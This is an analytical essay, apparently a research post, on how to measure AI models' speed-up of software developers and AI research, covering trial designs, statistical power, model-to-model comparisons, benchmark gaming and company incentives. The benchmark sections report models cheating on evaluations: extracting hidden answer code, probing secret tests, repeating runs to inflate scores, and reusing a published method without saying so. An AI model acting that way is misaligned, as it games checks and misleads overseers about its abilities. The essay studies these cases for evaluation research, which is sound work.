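
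The calculation leaves out how unpleasant developers find working without AI. One developer in the trial compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The pay also doesn't always go to the person doing the work. A participant in the first trial, commenting on Bloom's post, said that it had gone to their organization, Lightcone. Bloom withheld tasks from a trial that paid $150 an hour, so even the old rate didn't ensure that developers listed all their tasks. METR could have separated the effect of lower pay from that of reluctance to work without AI by randomly offering some developers $50 and others $150 and comparing how many accepted.

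### Could higher pay buy compliance?

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much they value AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month, which is $29 an hour for someone who earns $100 an hour. A trial that forbids AI on only half the tasks might have to pay less. Compensating a typical developer therefore seems affordable.

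METR regards this as weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, answers varied enormously, and the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location. Employees may also undervalue AI at work, since most of the benefit goes to their employer. METR suggests that a future survey could take AI away from some respondents for a month and also ask employers for their price.

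The spread of the answers matters more than the median. Half of the respondents would give up at least 29%, and some would give up more than their entire estimated salary. A payment that satisfies the typical developer would therefore still not attract the developers missing from the second trial. To include most of them, METR would have to pay everyone a high rate, or pay more to those who ask for more, which would encourage people to exaggerate.

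The price of trials is also likely to rise. METR points out that this may happen as the extra effort of working without AI grows. At $150 an hour, a task costs $300 if it takes 2 hours with AI and $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without it. At an AI company, the delay to research would be a bigger problem than the expense, and paying the staff would not make up for the delay.

Higher hourly pay would probably bring back some of the developers who declined, but it would do less to stop developers from withholding tasks. A developer with plenty to do can earn the same hourly rate from tasks they don't mind doing without AI. METR would have to tie the pay to a complete list of tasks, for example by randomizing everything a developer does in a given week. In its November pilot, METR avoided the problem by giving every participant an AI model.

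### Is refusal itself a warning sign?

Turning down paid work is stronger evidence that developers value working with AI than a survey answer is. The developers who declined gave up $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. Their refusal does not necessarily mean that AI speeds them up a great deal.

Developers who refuse to work without AI may not be any faster with it. In the first trial, developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and most of them kept using the tool afterwards. People may prefer AI because it makes work less tiring, or because they have got out of the habit of writing code by hand.

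Still, developers' overestimates of AI's benefit would have to have grown a lot since early 2025 to account for all of the speed-up they now believe in. Developers in early 2025 took about 1.5 times as long with AI as they believed (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If a developer who now believes in a 4x speed-up is wrong by the same factor, the true speed-up is still about 2.7x. The error may have changed since then, and nobody has measured it for the people who declined. But the developers of early 2025, who expected to save about a quarter of their time, were mostly willing to work without AI, and the pay cut does not fully explain why more developers refused by the end of the year.

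Refusals are therefore a good reason to distrust a low estimate, but researchers can't calculate a higher one from them. They would be more informative if a research group made the same offer to similar developers every few months, with the same pay and the same share of AI-free work, and recorded how many declined. This would be quick and cheap, and no one would have to finish a task. It would measure how much developers depend on AI, which could rise well before their research gets faster, or long after.

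## Alternative trial designs and what each gives up

When developers began refusing to work without AI, METR listed other ways to study productivity, including shorter trials, fixed tasks and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. All three still require some developers to work without AI. Comparing a new AI model with an older one avoids this requirement, and METR tried it in a pilot published in November 2026, but this design doesn't measure how much AI helps in total.

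### Short trials at higher pay

METR suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments, and possibly paying more, so that more developers take part and follow the rules. For example, developers could set aside one week, list everything they plan to do in it, and flip coins to choose which tasks they do without AI. Some people who would refuse to do this for months might accept it for a week.

Running the trial in a single week would shorten the lag and make the AI tools less likely to change partway through. Developers in METR's first trial worked about 31 hours each, spread over as much as five months. If 18 developers each worked 40 hours in the same week, they would complete about 360 two-hour tasks, the number needed to detect a 1.2x speed-up. Doubling METR's original rate to $300 an hour would raise their total pay from $108,000 to $216,000.

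This design mainly gives up long tasks. A task that takes 20 hours without AI would use up half the week, so the trial would mostly cover short tasks, and AI may save the most time on long ones. Developers can still withhold work by putting a task off until the week is over and then doing it with AI. Paskov and colleagues found the same trade-off when they interviewed people who run uplift studies: short, tightly controlled studies protect the comparison but may not reflect how people really use AI.

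### Assigning whole developers

In METR's trials, each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this to ease some of the problems caused by developers withholding tasks, but to make more developers decline to take part.

Assigning each developer to a group makes time easier to measure now that people run several AI agents at once. Researchers can measure how many hours a developer needs to finish a whole list of tasks, without having to divide an hour between three agents working on different tasks. Developers still have to submit their lists before they learn which group they are in.

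Half of the participants would have to give up AI completely, and some of them would probably quit when they learned this. Quitting after random assignment is worse than declining to join, because it can leave the two groups no longer comparable.

Suppose AI has no effect, and the groups with and without AI each have 5 fast developers who need one hour per task and 15 slower ones who need three. Both groups average 2.5 hours. If the five fast developers in the AI-free group quit, its average rises to 3 hours, and AI appears to give a 1.2x speed-up. If slow developers quit that group instead, AI appears to slow people down. Kelly and colleagues, who drew up 33 guidelines for trials of AI, recommend publishing a diagram of how many participants remained at each stage, which would at least reveal uneven losses.

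Power also falls, because differences in people's working speed no longer cancel out. If a fifth of the variance in task times lies between developers, and each completes 15 tasks, the trial needs 3.8 times as many tasks. Detecting a 1.2x speed-up would take about 1,370 tasks from 91 developers, instead of 360 from 24. Kelly and colleagues suggest measuring people's expertise and skill with AI beforehand and balancing the groups on both, which would recover some of the lost precision.

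A compromise is to randomly assign each developer some weeks with AI and some without. Each developer then serves as their own comparison, but has to accept whole weeks without AI.

### Fixed tasks

In a fixed-task trial, researchers assign everyone the same tasks, so developers can't hold back the ones on which AI helps most. The earlier trials at Google and with freelancers used this design, and METR is considering a return to it.

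Fixed-task trials give up realism, since participants work on unfamiliar code and a problem that somebody else chose. Automatic scoring can also mislead. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its index of research notes, summarizes a study of code that AI agents wrote for a well-known programming benchmark. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests. A fixed-task trial that relies on such tests could therefore count unusable work as finished.

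Good tasks are expensive to develop, and experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that organizations share a library of them. Sharing spreads the cost, but AI developers may optimize for tasks that many groups reuse. Participants also can't do the same task twice, because they would remember the solution.

A fixed-task trial still needs a group working without AI unless researchers get the AI-free times another way. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating once how long each task would take a person without AI, then timing people who do it with the latest model. For example, it estimates that writing a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours without AI. With 50 tasks that take an average of an hour each with AI, testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000. Using experts in a field such as AI research could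 cost ten times as much.

This method is inexpensive enough to repeat for every major release, but the total speed-up would only be as accurate as the estimates. If the interpreter really takes 40 hours by hand, its reported speed-up is twice the true one. But the same error affects every model, so it cancels out when researchers compare one model with the next. The method therefore measures change better than it measures the total effect of AI.

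If results vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, 50 tasks per model would be enough to reliably detect a change in speed by a factor of about 1.4. But part of that change may come from engineers' growing skill with AI. To separate this from the difference between the models, researchers have to test both models at the same time and randomly assign people to them.

### METR's comparison of two models

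In METR's pilot, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and a faster script lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers. Each participant had eight hours to work, not counting time when only the AI or the script was running.

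METR's reported 1.8x speed-up is the Opus 4.6 group's eight hours divided by the roughly 4.4 hours that people with Fable 5 needed to match that group's result. A single task can't show how much the speed-up would differ for other kinds of research. This task also had an unusually clear goal, whereas much of AI research is deciding what is worth trying.

Comparing a newer model with an older one deals with people's refusal to work without AI better than any other design. People in the control group had a model among the best available earlier that year, so they gave up a few months of progress instead of all AI assistance. The design also allows something like a placebo, because researchers could put both models behind the same interface and hide their names. Experienced users might still recognize a model from its style.

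Comparing models directly is also an efficient way to detect change. Detecting a rise from a 1.2x to a 1.4x speed-up takes about 2,000 tasks across two separate trials, each with its own AI-free condition. A direct comparison of the two models needs only about 500 because it estimates two averages instead of four.

Long tasks can cancel out this saving. In a trial like METR's pilot, each person contributes one result from eight hours of work, so 500 results would require 500 people and 4,000 hours, as much time as 2,000 two-hour tasks. Detecting a large difference costs much less. If results varied as much as task times did in METR's first trial, about 35 participants would be enough to detect a true speed-up of 1.8x, and paying them $150 an hour would cost $42,000.

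The lag is shorter but still exists. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by September, at least two months before METR published its result for Fable 5.

### What the 1.8x does and does not measure

The 1.8x excludes Opus 4.6's own effect on speed. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, the total speed-up over working without AI is 2.7x. If it slowed them as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's first participants, the total is about 1.5x.

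The figure also measures time saved, not the quality of the final result. People usually find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take longer. Suppose improvement grows with the square root of the time spent, and people with the newer model always achieve 35% more improvement in the same time. They would match the other group's eight-hour result in 8 ÷ 1.35² = 4.4 hours, so a 35% larger improvement would appear as a 1.8x speed-up. If progress levelled off more sharply, an even smaller difference in results could produce the same figure.

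The ratio can also depend on when researchers compare the groups. A better model might give people a large head start in the first hour that matters less by the eighth. If both groups reach the fastest speed that the hardware allows, their results will be the same even if one model is much better. A useful report would include each group's progress over the whole session and the time needed to match one result.

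People can easily mistake a productivity ratio between two models for the total effect of AI. In March 2026, METR researchers held a role-playing exercise in which they imagined working with AI that could complete tasks of about 200 hours. METR (2026) reports that most of them guessed they would get three to five times as much done, relative to using February 2026 models rather than working without AI. METR warns that the guesses may be too optimistic.

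The exercise gives a rough idea of how large a difference to plan for. It assumed that the future models could complete tasks 17 times as long as the February models could. If that made people 3 times as fast, and each doubling of task length had the same effect, one doubling would be worth about 1.3x. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 165 results. This estimate is a guess that rests on another guess, but it suggests that the 1.8x from METR's pilot is a large gain for one comparison.

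### Chaining comparisons across generations

In principle, researchers can multiply ratios between models to find the gain over several generations. If each of four new models makes people 1.3 times as fast as the one before, the total is 1.3⁴, or about 2.9x. On a log scale, the gains add up, and so do the squared standard errors:

standard error of the chain = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² + SE₄²)

If each comparison has a standard error of 0.1, the chain has a standard error of √0.04 = 0.2. The 95% interval runs from 1.07x to 1.58x for one comparison and from 1.9x to 4.2x for the whole chain. The chain would clearly show an acceleration, but not whether people had become twice or four times as fast.

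Even a standard error of 0.1 is expensive. With as much scatter as in METR's first trial, it requires about 154 results. At eight hours per result and $150 an hour, paying participants would cost about $185,000 per comparison.

Bias grows faster than random error because random errors partly cancel out. If every comparison overstates the gain by 5%, four of them together overstate it by 22%. A likely cause of this bias is that participants are used to the newer model and work clumsily with the older one.

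The standard error also leaves out differences between one trial's setting and the next. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, another LessWrong post, estimates how much repeated trials might disagree if AI's effect varied as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. Results could then range from 55% less time to 193% more, even without progress in AI. On the log scale, that is a spread of roughly 0.5, five times the standard error assumed for each comparison above. The amount of variation is borrowed from other fields, and comparing two similar models on the same task should give more consistent results than comparing AI with no AI in different settings. Even so, the interval for a chain may be too narrow.

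Chaining also fails if people's work changes along the way. Suppose someone using model A spends 20 hours on coding and 20 on analysis. Model B halves the time for coding, and model C halves it again, but neither helps with analysis. Once B makes coding cheaper, the person takes on more of it. The table shows how long the old and the new mix of work take with each model:

| | Original work | Later work, with more coding |
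|---|---|---|
| Hours with model A | 20 + 20 = 40 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Hours with model B | 10 + 20 = 30 | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| Hours with model C | 5 + 20 = 25 | 7.5 + 10 = 17.5 |
| Speed-up from A to C | 1.6x | 2.3x |

Comparing A and B on the original work gives a speed-up of 1.33x, and later comparing B and C on the new work gives 1.43x. Multiplying the two gives 1.9x, which is wrong for both kinds of work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) makes a related distinction between AI's effects on people's old tasks, on their new tasks and on the value of what they produce. These effects can differ substantially when people change what they work on.

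Using the same tasks throughout avoids this problem, but the tasks gradually stop resembling current research and may become too easy. If a newer model finishes a task within minutes, the time people need to read the instructions hides any further improvement.

Changes in working habits cause a different error. Both groups in each comparison have had similar practice with AI, so the ratio reflects only the models, and the chain misses anything people learn between comparisons. If practice made people 10% faster with any model between one comparison and the next, a chain of four comparisons would miss a gain of 1.1³, or about 1.33x, over the three gaps. This omission is serious for a warning about AI research, because better ways of working with AI speed up research as much as better models do.

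An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large overall change. Model comparisons are particularly prone to this. A series of results around 1.3x might look like steady, unremarkable progress, although four of them compound to nearly 3x.

Researchers can prevent errors from accumulating by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and comparing every new model with it directly. However, the reference model will eventually feel as restrictive as having no AI, and the company that runs it may withdraw it. A more practical plan is to compare neighbouring models most of the time and occasionally skip a generation as a check. This check is weak because, with a standard error of 0.1 for each comparison, it would reliably reveal a problem only if the direct and chained results differed by a factor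 of about 1.6.

### Staggered roll-outs inside companies

A company that adopts a new AI tool can give it to some teams a few weeks before the others and use the waiting teams as the control group. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this an underused opportunity, because many companies introduce products in phases anyway and an experiment would add little cost. The design also avoids having to recruit participants, since the people in the study are the ones whose productivity matters.

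At an AI company, a roll-out would nearly always compare a new model with an old one, because staff already use AI. People are less likely to object to waiting for an upgrade than to losing a tool they have. Measurement can start on the first day staff use a model, possibly before its public release, so the lag could be shorter than in any trial with outside participants.

The order in which teams get the model must be unrelated to how much they would gain from it. If managers give it to the keenest teams first, the comparison has the same selection effect as an ordinary survey of AI users. Choosing the order by lot would solve this. If a company won't do that, Kelly and colleagues recommend the strongest available non-randomized method, such as difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another.

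For example, suppose one team's average task time falls from 10 hours to 7 after it gets the new model, while the average for a team still waiting for the model falls from 12 hours to 11. The first team's time ratio is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70, and the waiting team's is 11 ÷ 12 = 0.92. Dividing 0.70 by 0.92 gives 0.76, so the estimated effect of the model is a 24% cut in time instead of 30%. The estimate is correct only if both teams would have improved at the same rate without the model, which nobody can verify.

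Teams in one company also affect each other. If a team still waiting for the new model uses code that another team wrote with it, the measured difference between them shrinks. In an AI company, the difference can also grow, because teams with the better model may start more experiments and take computing power from the rest. This makes the model look more helpful than it is for the company as a whole. Assigning the model to whole departments reduces the first problem but leaves few groups to compare, which lowers statistical power. Both problems remain as long as the departments share code or computers.

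Roll-outs usually rely on records the company already keeps, such as how much code staff add to its products. These records cost little to collect but are hard to interpret. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa examined Anthropic's report that contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa used standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive, a much weaker conclusion than an eightfold gain. Timing a random sample of tasks in each team would give a better measure at some extra cost.

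The company has to make half of its staff wait for a new model, which it may not want to do if it believes the model speeds up its research. At the pace of Anthropic's recent Opus releases, a four-week wait would take up more than half the average time between models. The company would also control the data and could decide not to publish them.

### What published guidelines recommend

Kelly and colleagues want researchers to publicly register a trial's full procedure and planned analysis before it starts, name one main outcome in advance, and report any later changes to the plan. In a model comparison like METR's pilot, this would mean deciding beforehand whether the main result is the time needed to match the other group, and at what point in the session to measure it. Otherwise, researchers could try several versions of the result and publish the most striking one.

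Registration matters especially for chaining, which depends on exact numbers. Kelly and colleagues cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent researchers reanalysed the data behind published results. These researchers reached the same general conclusion 74% of the time, but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. A research group running a series of trials could register one procedure and change only the models, which would save time and keep the results comparable.

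Under the guidelines, researchers may compare AI with no tool, another tool or people's usual way of working, as long as they justify the choice. Both groups should have the same interface and information, so that the AI is the only difference. A trial comparing two models should therefore use the same code editor and agent software for both. If the newer model comes with better software, the result measures the combined effect of the model and the software.

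Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also wanted researchers to state which existing technology the AI replaces, and proposed standard control groups for common settings. For model comparisons, a further rule could be to name the older model in every published ratio, since "1.8x over Opus 4.6" is much harder to misread than "1.8x".

Both sets of recommendations call for fixed model versions. One expert had noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update, and could no longer get the earlier version. An update that reaches only some participants may bias the comparison. The experts suggested that AI companies guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or give researchers controlled access to saved versions. Independent trials would then depend on cooperation from the companies whose models they test.

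Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested whether following their guidelines improves studies, and that smaller teams may struggle with the workload. For a warning system, registration and fixed versions seem worth the effort because they add little delay. For company roll-outs, independent checks of the data and analysis may matter more, since outsiders would otherwise have to trust the company's figures.

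### Which design suits which question

| Question | Suitable design | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI save time on people's current short tasks, compared with no AI? | Short, intensive trial at higher pay | Long tasks and people who still refuse |
| Does AI help people finish a whole list of work sooner, including with several agents at once? | Random assignment of whole developers | Power, and comparable groups if people quit |
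| Does AI save time on one well-defined kind of research work? | Fixed tasks, with and without AI | Familiar code and freely chosen work |
| How much faster are people with a new model than with the last one? | Two models on the same fixed tasks | The total effect of AI |
| How much have several generations of models added? | Chained comparisons, with occasional direct checks | Precision, and gains from practice |
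| Does a new model speed up work inside an AI company? | Staggered roll-out in random order | Clean separation of groups, and independence from the company |

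## How far trials resist being optimized for

The cheaper trial designs resemble benchmarks, because researchers set the tasks and can reuse them. This weakens one of the main reasons for running trials, which is that their results should be hard for AI developers to optimize for. METR, in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), called the method of its first trial promising as an early warning that AI is automating AI research. Whether the method justifies its cost depends largely on how hard its results are to optimize for.

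The argument for it has three steps:

1. A benchmark has fixed tasks and an automatic score, so a developer can train a model towards it.
2. A field trial, in which people do their own work, has new tasks, human participants and no answer key that anyone could reuse.
3. A developer therefore can't do much to raise a field trial's result except make people more productive.

### Training towards a benchmark

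AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Each attempt takes few resources when scoring is automatic. The acceleration Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, which companies had explicitly targeted.

Training on a field trial in the same way would be very expensive. At $300 in pay for each two-hour task, 100,000 attempts would cost $30 million. The feedback would also be poor, because tasks commonly take nearly twice as long as forecast for reasons unrelated to AI.

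Keeping a benchmark's answers secret gives only limited protection against cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. It could have done both even if OpenAI had never trained it on METR's tasks. The measured result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

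Some tests have no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. A developer can't easily train a model to satisfy those researchers, so a test like this has some of a trial's protection against being optimized for, and some of its cost.

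### A high score is not proof of gaming

People often say that developers have "gamed" a benchmark when scores rise quickly, but this can happen for quite different reasons:

| What happened | Benchmark score | Performance on new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the test's answers in training | Rises | Changes little |
| The model became more capable in general | Rises | Rises |
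| The developer fixed a weakness that earlier results revealed | Rises | Rises if the fix carries over |

AI models can be trained on a test's answers by accident. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. Owen and Bye first tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not been exposed to the paper. By the time they finished their write-up, companies had released newer models whose training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning that it had done so. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it can invent such methods, although nobody seems to have set out to beat the test.

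Genuine progress can also make a benchmark less useful. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an AI agent can reproduce scientific research by setting up the code, running the experiments and confirming the results. Aigazine, a news site, reports scores of 42% for Opus 4.1, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 78% for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Human reviewers then checked Opus 4.5's work and raised its score to 95%. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning it has almost no room to show further improvement.

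Saturation alone does not show gaming, because any system that keeps improving will eventually reach the top of a scale that ends at 100%. Scores on MMLU, an older benchmark of general knowledge, also rose toward the top of the scale. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. On CORE-Bench, the human check is evidence against one kind of gaming, because reviewers did not lower Opus 4.5's score, as they should have if it had merely learned to satisfy the automatic grader. But they can't rule out that the model had already seen some of the research during training.

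Poor performance on real work doesn't prove gaming either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results. The benchmarks may measure the models' abilities correctly, and the job may require other abilities as well.

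New tasks are the best way to tell these cases apart, and a field trial includes them automatically. A trial also has no maximum score, since a speed-up can grow from 2x to 10x. It can still stop being useful if people refuse to work without AI.

### How well live work protects a trial

METR's first trial fits the second step of the argument well. Developers supplied tasks that their projects still needed. About half of these tasks, Becker and colleagues note, did not yet formally appear in the project's public records, so an AI company could not have collected them beforehand.

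The trial also relied on human reviewers to decide whether work was good enough. METR later ran an AI agent on a small set of the same tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. A model trained only to pass tests would therefore have left the trial's participants with a lot of repair work, and the trial would have counted those hours against the model.

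Some of this protection is lost after the trial, because the finished code and the names of the projects are public. If METR returned to the same projects, a company could train a model to know them especially well, and the result would rise more there than on other projects. This would hardly be worth the effort for a trial like METR's second, which covered 143 repositories.

Human participants are an imperfect safeguard, because a model can also influence when they stop working. If people normally spend half an hour of a two-hour task checking the result, a model whose work looks convincing might lead them to skip the check, which would cut the time by 25% even if the model did nothing else to speed them up. Kelly and colleagues warn that models can optimize for speed without making people any more capable. A company might cause this unintentionally by training a model on users' approval.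 A reviewer who doesn't know whether AI helped would catch some of the missed errors, but trials that count a task as finished when the participant says so lack this protection.

### If companies already want productive users

One objection is that AI companies work every day to improve developer productivity, which these trials measure. Chan and colleagues point out that many recent products, such as Codex and Claude Code, focus on automating software engineering. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of their own contributors' productivity. Companies may also learn what to improve from a published trial. For example, a product team could work on fixing the likely causes of the slowdown in METR's first trial, such as unreliable output.

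Optimization spoils a measure when the number rises without the thing it stands for. If a company makes its model more reliable and developers finish their work sooner as a result, a later trial should show a larger speed-up. This is not much of a problem for the measure, because the developers are in fact working faster.

The objection has more force when the trial is used as a warning sign of faster AI research. Companies might fix the problems that slow people down in large open-source projects, while choosing experiments and interpreting results stay as slow as before. The trial would still measure open-source programming accurately but would become a worse guide to the speed of research. Researchers running the trials can limit this by changing the kinds of work they study, though this makes the results less comparable.

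Published diagnoses of a trial's results may also influence later models less than they seem to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed participants' conversations with AI in the Active Site biology trial. It found that models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The newer models already existed when the analysis came out in November, so it can't have guided their development. General progress more likely explains their improvement, especially as companies have good reasons not to help novices build viruses.

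### Changing the result without changing the model

The concern so far has been that a company might push a trial's result up, since a large effect could help sell its product. When the trial serves as a warning signal, the company may be more tempted to push the result down, because a large effect could trigger limits on its automated research if a rule ties those limits to the trial. *Comprehension Audits* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels of its productivity measures that would trigger such limits.

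A company can't easily lower a trial's result by making a public model worse, because paying customers would notice. Whoever designs the trial can move the result in either direction much more easily, for example by choosing who takes part. Suppose a model speeds up experienced maintainers of a project by 1.1x and newcomers by 2x. If speed-ups are averaged on a log scale, a trial of that model could accurately show about 1.24x with 80% maintainers or about 1.77x with 80% newcomers.

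The choice of tasks can affect a trial's result in a similar way. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no benefit on one route to a goal does not rule out a benefit on routes the study left out. A company that wanted a reassuring result could test AI on work that depends on years of unwritten knowledge and describe the setting as realistic, often accurately.

Researchers can also choose an outcome that favours one conclusion. Becker and colleagues cite field studies that found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and code submissions, which can rise without any gain in productivity. Even a good measure of time may miss what matters to an employer, so METR's 2026 survey asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent, their team or its leadership. A trial that recorded both could produce two quite different main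 results.

Participants in a trial may not always be using the model it names. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests for Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks where the safeguards diverted responses. A trial of the public Fable 5 would measure the mixture of models that customers get, but it might understate what Anthropic's own researchers can do if they work without the same safeguards. The gap would be wider if they already had an unreleased successor.

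### Company data and unpublished trials

Companies often control the people and data that researchers need. In Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, 573 consultants from the firm BCG tried data-science tasks outside their usual skills, some of them with ChatGPT. BCG supplied the participants, OpenAI staff helped design the tasks, and several of the authors worked for one of the two companies. Only certified academics can request the data. These arrangements gave the companies opportunities to influence the study that they would not have had in an independent one, though that does not mean anyone distorted the result. The researchers registered their plan in advance, published their analysis code, and reported the unflattering finding that consultants were no better at answering technical questions once they no longer had ChatGPT.

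Outsiders can check even less of the evidence on AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that much of it comes from researchers at AI companies, who have incentives to emphasize AI's contribution, and that the most informative data are proprietary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research also relied substantially on non-public evidence.

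Some trials never become public. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, nine were published and four were under review. The experts did not expect the other three to be published, because of proprietary or security concerns. That share, about one in five, is a poor estimate of how often AI companies withhold trials, since only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company. Readers also can't tell whether a study was kept secret for security reasons or to hide an unwelcome result. Published results can be uninformative too. One expert complained that companies' reports on their models often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

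Selective publication can make AI appear to change how fast people work when it doesn't. Suppose AI has no effect on speed, and a company runs five trials as precise as METR's first, with a standard error of 0.079. If it publishes only the trial with the largest time saving, the published result will on average be a 9% cut in time. Publishing only the trial with the smallest saving would instead make AI appear to slow people down by about 10% on average. This can happen without anyone falsifying data, and each trial would look sound on its own.

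### What preregistration and independent funding repair

Preregistration, which Kelly and colleagues recommend, keeps researchers from quietly switching outcomes after seeing the data. A public register also shows that a trial took place. In the example above, readers would see five registered trials but only one result, and could ask about the other four.

Registering a trial does not make it representative. A company can register a plan to study only experienced maintainers on their hardest work, follow the plan exactly and still get a misleadingly small effect. But registration at least makes that choice visible before the result is known.

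Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to share their data and code, and an independent party to check that the code produces the reported results. They cite evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share both. These checks can find mistakes and selective analysis, but they can't detect participants or tasks that were missing from the start.

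A group that doesn't depend on an AI company for funding can choose its own participants, test any public model and publish a result that the company dislikes. Paskov and colleagues argue that governments and philanthropists are well placed to pay for evaluations that no single organization has an incentive to run.

Funding does not secure access to unreleased models or to a company's researchers. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can guarantee the right to publish, but whether evaluators can get such a contract depends on their bargaining power. A trial of AI's effect on research inside a leading company would need that guarantee before it began, while the people running it can still refuse to proceed.

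### Why protection makes trials slow

The features that make a field trial hard to optimize for also make it expensive. Nobody can train a model on tasks that don't exist yet, but new tasks vary in difficulty, so researchers need more of them to get a precise result. New participants haven't practised the test, and a company can't tailor its product to them in advance. But each round needs new people, so a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run", as one interviewed expert put it.

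Using a fixed task saves much of this effort but loses some of the protection against optimization. METR's pilot task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, has a clear goal and a result that a computer can measure. It is much like the tasks in the index being built by OpenRSI, an open research community, where AI agents work on model development and try to improve their scores on fixed automatic checks. If companies trained their models on many such tasks, people using those models would probably speed up more on METR's task than on the rest of AI research.

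An AI assistant may also try to inflate a participant's score. In the test by Owen and Bye, both original models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance, and their records show that they recognized this would inflate the results. A participant in a fixed-task trial might notice such a trick, but might also accept it if they have only eight hours and are judged only on the score.

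Researchers could keep the task secret and replace it after every round. They could still compare two models fairly by testing both on the same new task. But they would have to design and pilot a task for each round, which would use up part of the time and money that reusing one task was meant to save.

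## Reading a trial result as a warning

Suppose a trial that nobody has optimized for finds that AI makes programmers three times as fast. AI research has then sped up by less than that, because programming is only part of research. To use the result as a warning, people have to convert it into a research speed-up and decide how large a result should count as a warning.

### From faster coding to faster research

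If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on coding and AI makes coding three times as fast, the same work takes 20 ÷ 3 + 20 = 26.7 hours. The whole job is then 1.5x faster. If p is the share of time spent on coding and s is the speed-up in coding:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

With p at one half, the overall speed-up can never exceed 2x, even if AI writes the code instantly.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they write more code when coding is faster. At Anthropic, some experiments never used to happen because coding a single idea could take two days, according to a researcher quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). With AI, researchers there try far more ideas. The additional experiments are worth something, so the real gain is larger than the formula's estimate. They are probably worth less than the experiments people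 would have run anyway, so research output grows more slowly than the amount of code.

This is why Kwa took Anthropic's report of eight times as much code per day to imply a gain of only "above 2x" for individual researchers. A simple economic model gives similar numbers. If research output grows with the square root of the amount of code and the square root of everything else, then eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If code matters less and output grows only with its cube root, the gain is 2x.

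A commenter on Kwa's post considers the opposite extreme, in which every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If the other work took half the time before AI, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore rules out such a strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code has little use. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

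### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if researchers did everything twice as fast, their company's progress would not double. Cotra explains that AI models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up.

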